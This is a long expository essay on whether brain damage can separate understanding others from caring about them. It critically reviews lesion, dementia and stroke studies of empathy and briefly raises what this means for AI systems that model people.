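# Understanding others without caring about them: evidence from brain damage and psychopathy, and what it implies for AI

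## The parts of empathy, and how brain damage can show that they are separate

Empathy is a loose name for the ways people register and respond to what others think and feel. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the English word little more than a century ago as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into" (Lockwood, 2016, *The anatomy of empathy*). The idea that empathy has parts is older. In 1759, Adam Smith separated a quick, involuntary sympathy from the ability to recognise a feeling without having it, and *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy* (Davis, 1980) took this distinction as its starting point. Neurologists and psychiatrists became interested because some of their patients seem to be impaired in one part of empathy but not another.

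A man who sells worthless investments to pensioners over the telephone might correctly infer from a widow's hesitation that she is afraid of outliving her savings, that she is ashamed to ask her son for advice, and that a kind word about her late husband will persuade her to buy. Her fear does not trouble him at all, and matters to him only because he can use it to make the sale.

This man understands other people normally, so he must lack something else. The same puzzle arises for AI systems that describe and predict what people think and feel. If such a system models people accurately, does it need anything more to care for them, whether caring means acting for their good, giving weight to their good for its own sake, or feeling something for them? Brain injury is the closest thing to an experiment that removes concern and leaves understanding intact. If an injury can do that, then understanding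 a person is not enough to produce concern, at least in humans. The evidence for such a clean split is weaker than people often say, but the argument about AI depends only partly on it.

### Four states under one name

*Cognitive empathy*, also called perspective-taking, is working out what another person thinks, wants or feels, whether or not one feels anything oneself. It is the only kind of empathy the salesman has for the widow. Psychologists also speak of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to others. They call it "cognitive" when it deals with beliefs and "affective" when it deals with emotions. The label "affective" misleads many readers, because affective theory of mind is still a form of cognitive empathy. For example, one can see that a colleague is jealous without feeling jealous oneself.

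*Affective empathy* is feeling something like what another person feels, because they feel it. For example, a man on a train hears strangers laughing behind him and his own mood lifts. He knows their laughter caused this, but he doesn't know what the joke was and feels neither goodwill nor ill will toward them. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025) repeats a widely used definition with four conditions: a person is in an emotional state, the state resembles someone else's, seeing or imagining the other's state caused it, and the person knows this. Without the last condition, the state is only emotional contagion, as when one crying baby sets off another. Affective empathy in this strict sense never occurs entirely without understanding, because knowing where the feeling came from takes a little understanding of the other person.

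*Empathic concern* is feeling for another person and wanting them to fare well. It need not match anything the other person feels. A woman who finds a stranger unconscious on the pavement may feel sorry for him and badly want him to recover, even though at that moment he has no feelings for her to share and no point of view for her to take up. Lockwood points out that this is why concern differs from affective empathy, though writers often equate the two.

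*Personal distress* is self-centred discomfort at another's suffering. For example, a passer-by sees an injured cyclist bleeding after a road accident, feels sick and hurries off. He has not wondered what she is going through, and his nausea does not resemble her pain. He wants his own discomfort to stop, and leaving does that, though helping her might too.

Most real episodes of empathy mix these states. In *These Things Called Empathy*, the psychologist Daniel Batson nonetheless argues that they are separate psychological states that share a label, not components of one larger thing. If he is right, saying that a patient has "lost empathy" leaves open which of these states the patient has lost.

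"Affective empathy" has no settled meaning in the literature. Lockwood reserves it for shared feeling. *Susceptibility to positive versus negative emotional contagion* (2024) and *Empathy and psychopathology in children and adolescents* (2024) both extend it to concern for others. Researchers who use the field's most popular questionnaire often count personal distress as well. Shamay-Tsoory (2011), in *The Neural Bases for Empathy*, includes emotional contagion, shared pain and the recognition of emotions under "emotional empathy", although recognising an emotion is cognitive on the definitions above. Empathy itself is defined just as inconsistently. A review by Cuff and colleagues found 43 distinct definitions, according to *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026). Two teams can therefore both report impaired affective empathy when one asked patients how tender-hearted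 they are and the other showed them photographs of faces. The only safe way to interpret such findings is to check what the participants did in each study.

### Why damage tells more than a scan

Much of what people believe about empathy in the brain comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Lockwood describes the experiment that became the model for later studies. Tania Singer and colleagues scanned volunteers whose partners sat in the same room. On some trials the volunteer received a painful stimulus, and on others a cue showed that the partner was receiving one. The anterior insula, a folded region of cortex, and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responded in both cases. Regions that process the bodily aspects of pain responded more to the volunteer's own pain.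 The team interpreted the overlap as a neural marker of empathy.

The overlap is real, but it does not show that people need those regions to empathise. *Group Studies in Experimental Neuropsychology* (Fellows, 2012) gives the example of a gambler at a blackjack table who is calculating odds, remembering his recent losses and perhaps imagining how he will explain them to his wife, all while his heart pounds. A region that is active in the scanner might produce the decision, or it might only raise his heart rate. Similarly, an insula that becomes active when a partner is in pain might be involved in the shared feeling, or only in the bodily arousal that accompanies it. Careful experimental design can rule out some explanations, but the evidence is still correlational.

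Patients with lesions (areas of damaged brain tissue) offer a different kind of evidence. If losing a brain region leaves people unable to do something they could do before, then the region was necessary for it in those people. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) cautions that when damage to one structure impairs a function, this shows that such damage is enough to cause the impairment, but not whether damage elsewhere would cause it too. A function can depend on a whole circuit, and an injury anywhere along it may have much the same effect.

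Strokes, tumours and accidents also make poor experiments, because they do not affect people at random and the damage does not follow the boundaries of brain regions. Fellows gives the example of impulsive patients with frontal lobe injuries, who may have become impulsive because of the injury or may have been injured because impulsive people have more accidents. Empathy is especially open to this doubt, because healthy people differ so widely in it that a cold patient may have been cold before the injury. Researchers guard against this by testing groups instead of single cases and by including patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, who have also been through an injury and its aftermath. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (2023) explains that when two regions are always damaged together, mapping cannot show which of them mattered, however many patients are studied. Intact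 regions may also work badly once they lose their connections to a damaged one, so the missing tissue does not always account for all of a patient's symptoms.

### Dissociations, single and double

To show that two abilities are separate, researchers look for patients who have one without the other. For example, a group of patients might be able to say what the characters in a story believe but not what they feel. This pattern, called a single dissociation, suggests, but does not prove, that the brain handles beliefs and feelings in different ways.

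Another possible explanation is that the questions about feelings were harder. A single weakened system can be good enough for an easy task but not for a difficult one. The psychologist Tim Shallice illustrated this with reading. Some patients can read common words but not rare ones, and nobody proposes a separate brain system for rare words.

In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test, the double dissociation, in which one patient fails task A but passes task B, and another passes A but fails B. Difficulty alone cannot easily explain this pattern, since each task would have to be harder than the other. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes two well-known patients from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fit the prevailing theory that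 memories pass through a short-term store on their way to a long-term one, since HM might have lost only the later stage. KF, who had suffered a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. If memories could reach the long-term store only through the short-term one, his long-term learning should have been impaired too. Psychologists shifted towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

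The exact definition of a double dissociation still matters, because damage to a single system can produce what looks like one. Shallice showed that this can happen when performance on one task stays high under mild damage and then drops sharply, while performance on the other declines steadily. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how.

| | Damage to the one shared system | Task A | Task B |
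|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 30% | 95 | 70 |
| Patient 2 | 70% | 10 | 30 |

A double dissociation is convincing only if patient 1 scores higher than patient 2 on task A, and patient 2 scores higher than patient 1 on task B. A single system whose performance only falls with damage cannot produce this crossover. If we know only that patient 1 does better on A than on B, and that patient 2 does better on B than on A, patient 2 could still be worse than patient 1 at both tasks. Many studies of empathy compare each group of patients with healthy people but never compare the patient groups with each other, so they don't check for the crossover.

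Even a proper crossover doesn't prove that two systems are separate. Davies argues that inferring separate systems from a double dissociation is an ordinary scientific inference to the best explanation, and that rival explanations remain possible. For example, two tasks might use the same two components, with each task relying more on a different one. Partial damage to one component or the other would then produce the crossover, even though neither task has its own system. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, extends the objection to tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely.

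Zaki and Ochsner, in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Sharing and Understanding Others' Emotions*, trace much of the apparent separation between shared feeling and mental inference to the materials that experimenters use. Those who study shared feeling tend to show people emotional images without giving them a task, whereas those who study mental inference tend to present written stories or cartoons and ask for explicit judgments. The two kinds of experiment mostly activate different brain regions. When volunteers watch something closer to ordinary life, such as a film of people talking, and have to judge what those people are thinking or feeling, regions from both sets become active. In one of Zaki's own experiments, volunteers rated, moment by moment, how good or bad a speaker on video was feeling. Activity in both sets of regions predicted how closely their ratings matched the speaker's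 own. So it may well be that an injury can leave a person with understanding but little shared feeling, while in an uninjured person the two constantly inform each other.

### The Interpersonal Reactivity Index

Much of the evidence about patients comes from a questionnaire called the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI). Davis devised it because earlier questionnaires combined thoughts and feelings into a single empathy score. The IRI has 28 statements, divided into four scales of seven, and respondents rate each statement from 0 (does not describe me well) to 4 (describes me very well).

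| Scale | A sample item, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | When someone has annoyed me, I try for a time to imagine being in their position |
| Empathic concern | I often feel tenderness and worry for those who are worse off than I am |
| Personal distress | I fall apart at the sight of somebody in urgent need of help |
| Fantasy | After a film, I have felt as if I were one of the people in it |

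Davis's questionnaire is reasonably well constructed. Davis gave the final version to more than 1,100 psychology students and found the same four clusters of answers in men and women. When 109 students took it again about two months later, their scores on each scale correlated with their earlier scores at between 0.61 and 0.81. The scales are also fairly independent. Perspective-taking and empathic concern correlated at about 0.3, and empathic concern had almost no relation to personal distress (0.11 in men, 0.01 in women). Students who described themselves as soft-hearted were hardly more likely than others to say they go to pieces in a crisis, which is some evidence from healthy people that concern and distress differ.

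The IRI has no item about sharing a feeling with a real person. The closest is a statement about getting involved in the feelings of characters in a novel, which belongs to the fantasy scale. Davis's 45-item draft included a statement about being happy for a friend who reports good fortune, which comes near, but it clustered only weakly with the other concern items and was not in the final version. Lockwood concludes that the index has no specific measure of vicarious experience. Researchers have still long treated the concern and distress scales as its measure of affective empathy. Even Singer's team, in the experiment on shared pain, used the concern scale as one of two questionnaire measures to check whether more empathic volunteers showed stronger brain responses. A later instrument, the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy, contains items on catching other people's moods,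 and its makers deliberately left out items about sympathy.

The other scales also have problems. Only two of the seven personal distress items mention another person who is hurt or in need. The rest concern emergencies and tense situations generally, so an anxious person could score high without being much affected by anyone's suffering. The perspective-taking items ask whether people try to see other points of view, and several are about fairness in an argument. None of them tests whether the respondent understands other people correctly, and the telephone salesman could truthfully give himself a low score. Because trying to understand people is different from succeeding, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, measure willingness to empathise separately from skill.

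Brain damage makes self-ratings harder to interpret, because an injury that changes how a patient responds to others may also change how well he notices his own responses. He may rate himself as he remembers being before the injury. *Loss of empathy in stroke* (2024) reports that relatives of people who lose empathy after a stroke often call them selfish and indifferent to others' distress. A patient who does not see this in himself will not record it on a form. A normal concern score after brain damage could therefore mean either that the patient still feels concern or that he has not noticed its loss. Asking the family helps only in part, because relatives see what the patient does but have to guess what he feels.

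## Perspective-taking and shared feeling after frontal lobe damage

Questionnaires alone cannot show whether an injury has separated understanding from feeling, so Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry combined the IRI with two tests that have right and wrong answers. In *Two systems for empathy* (2009), they compared patients with damage to two different parts of the frontal lobes and concluded that one part is necessary for cognitive empathy and the other for emotional empathy. Later reviews often cite this double dissociation as evidence that empathy has two systems. The team compared the patient groups with each other, as such a claim requires, but the published scores fit the claim poorly. No group of patients combined a good understanding of others with low concern for them.

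### The 2009 study

Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues wanted to decide between two models of how emotional and cognitive empathy are related. In the dependence model, emotional empathy (catching other people's emotions) comes first, both in evolution and in childhood, and cognitive empathy (taking their perspective) builds on it, so a patient who loses emotional empathy must also lose cognitive empathy. In the exclusivity model, the two have separate origins in the brain, so an injury can remove either one and spare the other.

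A patient with poor cognitive empathy and normal emotional empathy fits both models, because even if cognitive empathy depends on emotional empathy, it can be impaired while emotional empathy stays intact. Only a patient with poor emotional empathy and normal cognitive empathy counts against that dependence.

The team recruited 11 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which helps people value outcomes and make social judgments. They also recruited eight patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, a ridge on the outer side of the frontal lobe. The corresponding area in monkeys contains mirror neurons, cells that fire both when the animal acts and when it watches another animal act. The researchers suspected that a similar mechanism lets people feel the emotions they see in others. For comparison, they tested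 11 patients with damage further back in the brain and 34 healthy people.

Everyone filled in the IRI, with each scale rescored to run from −14 to +14. The researchers averaged the perspective-taking and fantasy scales to measure cognitive empathy, and the concern and personal distress scales to measure emotional empathy. In the second test, participants looked at 52 photographs of people's eyes and chose which of two words described the emotion.

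The third test consisted of eight stories about what one person thinks another person thinks, known as second-order false-belief stories. For example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room. Ben moves them to a shelf, unaware that Anna is watching through the door. When asked where Ben thinks Anna will look, participants should answer the drawer, even though Anna knows the keys are on the shelf. Participants kept a copy of each story in front of them, so they didn't have to memorise it. A control question checked that they had followed the plot, and the researchers excluded patients who had difficulty with it.

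Patients with vmPFC damage did worse than every other group on the stories and on the two "cognitive" questionnaire scales. Patients with inferior frontal damage did worse than the healthy and posterior groups at recognising emotions from eyes and, according to the paper's text, on the "emotional" scales. The researchers then combined the four measures into a cognitive index and an emotional index and compared the two frontal groups directly. They found a crossover, with the vmPFC group scoring lower on the cognitive index and the inferior frontal group scoring lower on the emotional one.

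For this crossover, F(1,17) = 15.8 and P = 0.001. F compares how much the gap between a patient's two index scores differs between the groups with how much that gap varies among patients within each group. The numbers in brackets reflect the two groups and 19 patients. If the groups did not really differ in this gap, F would usually be around 1, and a value of 15.8 or higher would turn up in about one in a thousand such studies. The result held when the researchers adjusted for age, education, verbal ability, depression, lesion size and time since injury.

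The crossover appears in the group averages, but many individual patients did not show it. Only five of the 11 vmPFC patients scored at least one standard deviation below average on the cognitive index, and only four of the eight inferior frontal patients scored that low on the emotional index. One vmPFC patient had a low emotional score, and one inferior frontal patient had a low cognitive score.

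### The published scores

The paper also gives each group's average on the four questionnaire scales. The last row below averages the printed means for concern and distress, which is how the researchers defined emotional empathy. That row does not come from the paper.

| IRI scale | vmPFC | Inferior frontal | Posterior | Healthy | P for group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | −2.50 | 5.62 | 2.60 | 5.10 | 0.0001 |
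| Fantasy | −3.88 | 2.71 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Empathic concern | 2.88 | 6.32 | 3.20 | 6.00 | 0.08 |
| Personal distress | 2.38 | 0.09 | −5.40 | −0.50 | 0.04 |
| Concern and distress averaged | 2.63 | 3.21 | −1.10 | 2.75 | |

The inferior frontal group has the highest emotional empathy score of the four groups in these figures, although the text describes this group as impaired. The posterior group, which the text describes as normal, has by far the lowest. The table marks the inferior frontal group's distress score as significantly different from all the others, but it is close to the healthy group's score.

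A printing error could explain this. If the distress scores of the inferior frontal and posterior groups were swapped, the inferior frontal group would have the lowest average and the table would roughly match the text. Nothing published confirms this. The table appeared when *Brain* put *Two systems for empathy* (2009) online in October 2008. The paper came out in print the following March, and no correction seems to have followed. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* (Clements, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) pooled the three patient groups for a meta-analysis, and its averages for perspective-taking and distress match the scores in the table.

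Swapping the distress scores would not change the result for concern. The inferior frontal patients reported slightly more concern for others than healthy people did. At most, they had lost some personal distress. They also had trouble reading emotions from eyes, which is a deficit in cognitive empathy on the definitions used here. Across all participants, emotion recognition correlated weakly with distress (0.29) and hardly at all with concern (0.02).

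The inferior frontal patients could work out what one person thinks another person thinks, but had trouble telling from a person's eyes that she was worried. That is evidence that patients can lose one kind of understanding and keep another. None of the tests measured whether patients came to feel what another person felt. This weakens the case against the dependence model, which depends on finding patients who have lost shared feeling but kept their understanding.

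The vmPFC group had the lowest average for concern of the four groups, although it is often described as having lost cognitive empathy and kept emotional empathy. The groups did not differ significantly on this scale (P = 0.08), but with 11 patients, that is poor evidence that concern had survived. The gap between the vmPFC patients and healthy people works out at about 0.6 standard deviations, and a study this small would often miss a real difference of that size. The four groups also ranked in the same order on concern as on perspective-taking. Four averages are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that any group understood others well and cared about them less.

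The location of the damage is also uncertain. Twenty of the 30 patients had suffered a head injury, usually a closed one, in which nothing pierces the skull. Such an injury can tear connections far from the damage visible on a scan. The researchers excluded patients with obvious widespread damage but acknowledged that the remaining patients might still have some. For 25 patients they had only CT scans, which show less detail than MRI. They still assigned the damage to numbered Brodmann areas, which anatomists define by how cells are layered under a microscope. They advised caution about conclusions that depend on that layering.

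Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues also conceded that the two systems might partly overlap. Both kinds of frontal damage seemed to lower both kinds of empathy somewhat, though not significantly, and they thought a larger and more uniform sample might have shown this more clearly. If the systems did overlap, the vmPFC would matter most for cognitive empathy but also contribute to emotional empathy. They cited Heberlein and Saxe, who argue that separable processes need not always work separately.

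### Other results from the same laboratory

Shamay-Tsoory's earlier work is more consistent with partly overlapping systems for cognitive and affective empathy than with two independent ones. In 2004 her group compared 36 patients with prefrontal damage, 15 with parietal damage and 19 healthy people. The prefrontal patients, especially those with damage to the medial and orbital regions (the inner surface and the underside of the frontal lobes), were impaired in both kinds of empathy, although the two kinds seemed to relate to different mental abilities.

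The studies might disagree partly because they measured affective empathy differently. Clements and colleagues note that the 2004 study used a separate questionnaire about emotional responses instead of the IRI's concern and distress scales. The later vmPFC group reported more personal distress than healthy people, which raised its emotional score. A patient who feels little for others but panics in emergencies could therefore appear impaired on the 2004 measure but normal on the 2009 one.

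The laboratory's results on theory of mind are also hard to reconcile. In 2006 it reported that the vmPFC is involved in understanding stories about what people feel but not stories about what they believe. In its 2009 study, however, vmPFC patients did badly on false-belief stories. A review of this area, *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing*, draws on the laboratory's other lesion studies to suggest that the vmPFC is necessary for affective but not cognitive empathy, the reverse of the 2009 conclusion. Differences in terminology explain some of this conflict, but not the disagreement over false beliefs. The "affective" task in the review is to grasp the feeling behind an ironic remark, which is a form of cognitive empathy.

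Other groups have found wider problems after vmPFC damage. Scheffer and colleagues list studies in which such patients had trouble recognising emotions from faces and voices, a problem the 2009 vmPFC group did not have. They also describe patients whose bodies reacted less to pictures of people in pain, and others who behaved less generously in experiments with money. In a later review, Shamay-Tsoory kept the two systems but assigned them to larger networks, adding the inferior parietal lobule to the emotional one and the temporoparietal junction and medial temporal lobe to the cognitive one. Damage in many places could then impair either kind of empathy. This fits the 2009 data, in which seven of the posterior patients, with damage around a groove called the superior temporal sulcus, also did badly on the false-belief stories, although they rated their own perspective-taking as normal.

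### Self-rated empathy across 29 studies

A meta-analysis can partly make up for small groups. Clements and colleagues combined 29 studies that compared adults with brain injuries to people without them. The injuries affected many parts of the brain, and their causes included head trauma, strokes, tumours and epilepsy surgery. All the studies measured empathy with self-report questionnaires.

Clements and colleagues measured affective empathy with questionnaires mainly about sharing emotions, rather than using concern or distress as the Haifa group did. They acknowledge that these questionnaires also contain some items on concern and distress. For cognitive empathy, they preferred the perspective-taking scale alone, because imagining oneself as a character in a novel is not the same as understanding a real person.

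They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. A *g* of −0.68 means the patients' average is about two-thirds of a standard deviation below that of healthy people. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient scores lower than about 75% of healthy people.

| | Studies | *g* | 95% prediction interval |
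|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 19 | −0.68 | −1.40 to 0.04 |
| Affective empathy | 12 | −0.43 | −1.17 to 0.31 |
| Empathic concern | 17 | −0.38 | −1.38 to 0.62 |
| Personal distress | 10 | −0.08 | −1.62 to 1.45 |

People with brain injuries reported less cognitive empathy, affective empathy and concern than healthy people, and about the same amount of distress. The averages are fairly precise. For concern, the 95% confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty about the average effect, runs from −0.63 to −0.13. The prediction interval, which shows where the true effect in a new, similar study would probably lie, runs from a very large loss of concern to a moderate gain. All four prediction intervals include zero, so some groups of patients may have lost nothing. The interval for distress is so wide that we can conclude little from the average of almost zero, since some injuries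 may raise distress while others lower it.

The table is weak evidence that brain injury harms understanding more than feeling, because most of the studies measured only one of the two, and different studies tested different patients. Only six measured cognitive and affective empathy in the same people, and Clements and colleagues warn against comparing the two averages directly. The averages also can't reveal a dissociation. An estimated 31% of patients have low cognitive empathy and 35% have low affective empathy, compared with 12% and 20% of healthy people, but these could be mostly the same patients or mostly different ones. The estimates also rest partly on simulated scores, because few of the studies reported how many patients scored low.

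Only four studies per measure covered frontal damage. People with this damage rated their own cognitive empathy much lower than healthy people did (*g* = −1.43), whereas the reduction in concern was smaller and uncertain (*g* = −0.47, confidence interval −1.02 to 0.07). Only damage to the insula was associated with a large loss of concern. If these figures are right, frontal damage tends to reduce understanding more than concern, the opposite of the telephone salesman's case.

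Self-ratings may be inaccurate because they depend on patients' insight into themselves. Patients consistently report fewer problems with their own empathy than their friends and relatives report in them. Tests with right and wrong answers also tend to show larger deficits than self-ratings do. In another meta-analysis, cited by Clements and colleagues, adults with head trauma scored 1.24 standard deviations below healthy people at inferring others' emotions. If patients notice that they misread people but not that they have become colder, self-ratings will make concern look better preserved than it is.

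### Beliefs and emotions in frontotemporal dementia

Further evidence comes from the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, in which parts of the frontal and temporal lobes gradually waste away. Patients often become tactless, apathetic and cold towards their families, and the change in how they treat other people can be dramatic. The damage is less confined than that from a stroke and spreads as the disease advances, so it is weak evidence about what any single brain region does.

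*Affective Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (Carr and Mendez, 2018) combined ten studies. Patients scored 0.98 standard deviations below healthy people on measures of affective empathy, and 1.12 below on the IRI's concern scale, a far larger loss of concern than the average after brain injury. Part of this result arises because loss of empathy is one of the official criteria for the disease, so people who stay warm are less likely to be diagnosed and enter the studies. The one study of the concern scale that found no clear effect had used older criteria, which put less weight on social and emotional changes.

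The results also depend on who fills in the questionnaire. According to the text of the meta-analysis, carers in one of the ten studies reported a large loss of empathy (−1.54), while patients reported little or none (−0.38). The table in the same paper gives these figures the other way round. The text fits other evidence better, because *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking* (Healey and Grossman, 2018) describes several studies in which patients with this dementia overrated their own empathy, personality or abilities. Carers have biases too, because living with someone who has stopped responding to them is exhausting and may affect their answers.

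Healey and Grossman reviewed studies that tested the same patients' understanding of both other people's beliefs and their emotions. In one of these studies, Cerami and colleagues showed patients short comic strips and asked them to choose the right ending. For some strips, patients had to work out what a character intended. For others, they had to work out what would suit a character's feelings, and for a third set, only what would physically happen next. Patients with mild dementia did worse than healthy people on both intentions and emotions, and they scored significantly lower on emotions than on intentions, although the two sets were equally difficult.

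Torralva and colleagues used stories in which someone makes a social blunder, such as a guest who complains about the soup without realising he is talking to the cook. Patients with mild or moderate dementia had to explain what the speaker had meant and how the other person felt. The mild group did better than the moderate group on the first question but not on the second. Healey and Grossman take this as a sign that understanding of emotions fails earlier than understanding of beliefs, though even the mild group was impaired on both questions. Answers about the speaker's intention also depended on mental flexibility, measured by a card-sorting test, but answers about the other person's feelings did not.

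An experiment on healthy men fits this distinction. Kalbe and colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. The men became worse at inferring what a cartoon character was thinking of, but not at inferring what he liked.

All of these tests measure cognitive empathy. The comic-strip test is called the Story-based Empathy Task, but as Healey and Grossman point out, nobody asks the patients whether they share the character's emotion. The results suggest that understanding beliefs and understanding emotions rely on partly different processes, but not that a person who has lost concern for others can still do either.

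More recent evidence makes even this distinction less clear. Tripodi, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and cognitive theory of mind and associated brain functional alterations*, gave the comic-strip test to 67 patients with four forms of frontotemporal dementia. Twenty-three had the behavioural variant, 13 had a form that begins in the right temporal lobe, and 31 had forms that mainly affect language. The four groups had similar scores for both intentions and emotions, so patients whose main problem was language had about as much trouble as those whose main problem was social behaviour. The groups also had similar scores on the strips about physical events, which don't involve minds. However, the groups were small, and the healthy volunteers did not take the test, so the researchers used published norms to decide which scores were abnormal.

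Some of the difficulty could come from a general decline in reasoning. The disease also impairs memory and attention, which long stories in particular strain. But *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* argues that patients have a separate problem with theory of mind. They fail tests that range from understanding simple false beliefs to recognizing complicated blunders, and their scores often have little relation to their other mental abilities. Under either explanation, these patients have trouble understanding other people as well as being cold toward them.

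Baez and colleagues came closer to measuring concern directly. They showed patients pictures of one person hurting another, by accident or on purpose, and asked whether the act was deliberate and how sad they felt for the victim. The patients had abnormal scores on both questions. Their difficulty in judging intention disappeared when the researchers adjusted for general problems with planning and mental control, but their reduced sadness did not. So poor reasoning does not fully explain the loss of concern, at least if patients could report their own feelings accurately.

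Carr and Mendez found mixed results when they looked at tasks instead of ratings. In the study by Oliver and colleagues, patients' shared feeling and concern in response to emotional scenes were both about half a standard deviation below normal, and neither difference was statistically clear. Another task in Carr and Mendez's analysis showed a loss three times as large, but it came from a set of tests that Tripodi and colleagues use to measure emotion recognition. Some results in this meta-analysis of affective empathy may therefore reflect a failure to recognize emotions.

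Comparing frontotemporal dementia with Alzheimer's disease separates perspective-taking from concern more directly. Dermody and colleagues, whose work Healey and Grossman describe, used the IRI to assess patients with each disease. Perspective-taking was low in both groups, but concern was low only in frontotemporal dementia. In Alzheimer's disease, the perspective-taking deficit disappeared after the researchers adjusted for overall mental decline. So people who struggle to take another person's point of view can still care about that person. Neither disease produced the opposite pattern, in which perspective-taking stays normal and concern is lost.

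## Sharing another's feeling: insula damage, stroke and people born without pain

None of the studies of frontal damage tested whether patients shared another person's feelings. Research on pain comes closer, because pain is easy to show on film and almost everyone knows what it is like. The leading theory is that people share someone's pain by partly reusing the brain systems that register their own pain. If so, patients with damage to those systems should still be able to see that someone is hurt but no longer be troubled by it. This prediction is largely untested, because most studies of patients measured only whether they recognised another person's pain or emotion. The theory also suggests that people who have never felt pain should have trouble sharing it, which is only partly true.

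### From seeing pain to feeling it

Suppose a man hits his thumb with a hammer. Nerve endings in the thumb detect the damage and send signals to his brain. The resulting pain has a sensory side, which includes its location and strength, and an affective side, which includes how unpleasant it is and how much he wants it to stop. Zaki, Wager and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Anatomy of Suffering* that hypnosis and opioid drugs can change one side more than the other.

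Now suppose he watches a friend do the same thing. His own thumb sends no signal, but according to the shared-activation account, seeing the blow still activates some of the regions that his own injury would, mainly the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex (some researchers call this part anterior, others middle). That activity gives him an unpleasant feeling that resembles his friend's. If he also knows that the feeling comes from his friend's injury, he has affective empathy.

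In *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?*, the philosophers de Vignemont and Jacob distinguish empathy from contagion. In their view, someone who empathises imagines the affective side of another person's pain, while someone who catches the pain imagines its sensory and bodily side. If a man hits his thumb with a hammer and a bystander winces and pulls in his own thumb, the bystander has caught the pain in this sense, whether or not he feels anything for the man.

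Feeling pain and seeing others in pain reliably activate some of the same brain regions. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* pooled scans of 1,112 people and found that seeing others in pain consistently activated the cingulate region and the anterior insula on both sides. Zaki, Wager and their co-authors write that people with stronger responses in these regions tend to report more empathy and to give up more to spare someone else pain. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* describes an experiment in which volunteers found painful heat more intense and unpleasant while they watched an actor receive it too, especially if they liked the actor. Sutherland (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons Respond to Pain in Self and Others*, reports that Christian Keysers and colleagues found individual cells in the anterior cingulate cortex of rats that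 respond both to the rat's own pain and to another's.

But the insula and cingulate cortex also respond to many things that don't hurt, including anything that grabs attention. The hammer blow might activate them, whether felt or seen, only because it is startling. Zaki and colleagues suggest checking whether the activity common to felt and observed pain also appears when people look at disgusting pictures, lose money or do mental arithmetic. If it appears during arithmetic, it probably reflects arousal. If it appears only when people are in pain, expect pain or see someone else in pain, the case for shared pain is much stronger.

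Another approach is to dull people's own pain and see whether they respond less to other people's. Some experiments with placebo painkillers have found weaker brain responses to others' pain, but placebos also reduce stress and anxiety. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* describes a more specific test, in which researchers persuaded 45 volunteers that a gel had numbed their right hand. The volunteers then felt less pain in that hand than in the left, but pictures of injured right hands affected their ratings and brain activity as much as pictures of injured left hands. So the shared part of pain, if there is one, probably doesn't include the feeling of pain in a particular hand, though it might include pain's unpleasantness.

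All of these results could occur even if the overlap merely accompanied affective empathy. To show that the shared regions are necessary for it, researchers would need patients who feel less when others are hurt because those regions are damaged, and comparison patients with damage elsewhere who feel as much as before. They would also have to check that the patients still notice others' pain, since failing to notice it could also make them feel less.

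The anterior insula could be necessary for sharing another person's pain even in someone who has never felt pain, so whether sharing pain requires having felt it is a separate question.

### Inferring feelings after a stroke

*Acute lesions that impair affective empathy* (Leigh, Oishi and colleagues, 2013) appears to provide this kind of evidence. The researchers tested 27 people who had just had a stroke in the right hemisphere and 24 hospital patients without neurological damage. They expected that damage to any of six areas on the right side would impair affective empathy. These included the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex, the amygdala and the temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe). Low scores were associated with damage to these areas, particularly the temporal pole and anterior insula. The patients with low scores were older than the others, but their strokes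 were no larger.

*Social cognitive function in stroke survivors*, a review of 62 studies by Davlasheridze, Rafsten and colleagues (2025), adds that the patients were tested within two days of the stroke, before the brain had much time to adapt. The review reports that 14 patients, or 58.33%, had impaired affective empathy. That percentage fits a total of 24 people, but there were 27 patients, so either three had no score or someone divided by the number of controls.

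These patients may not have lost any ability to share other people's feelings, because Leigh's team defined affective empathy as "making inferences about how another person feels", which this report calls cognitive empathy. Oishi later led a similar study of 30 stroke patients. Davlasheridze and colleagues report that the patients watched short videos or listened to stories, then answered yes/no and multiple-choice questions about what the people in them felt. The telephone salesman would probably do well on this test, since a person could get every answer right without feeling anything.

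Leigh's team also tested whether patients could tell a speaker's emotion from tone of voice. Every patient with impaired "affective empathy" had trouble with this too, but many patients who had trouble with tone of voice did well on the empathy test. This single dissociation may only mean that the tone-of-voice test was harder, so it is not evidence that the patients with impaired affective empathy had lost a separate capacity to share feelings.

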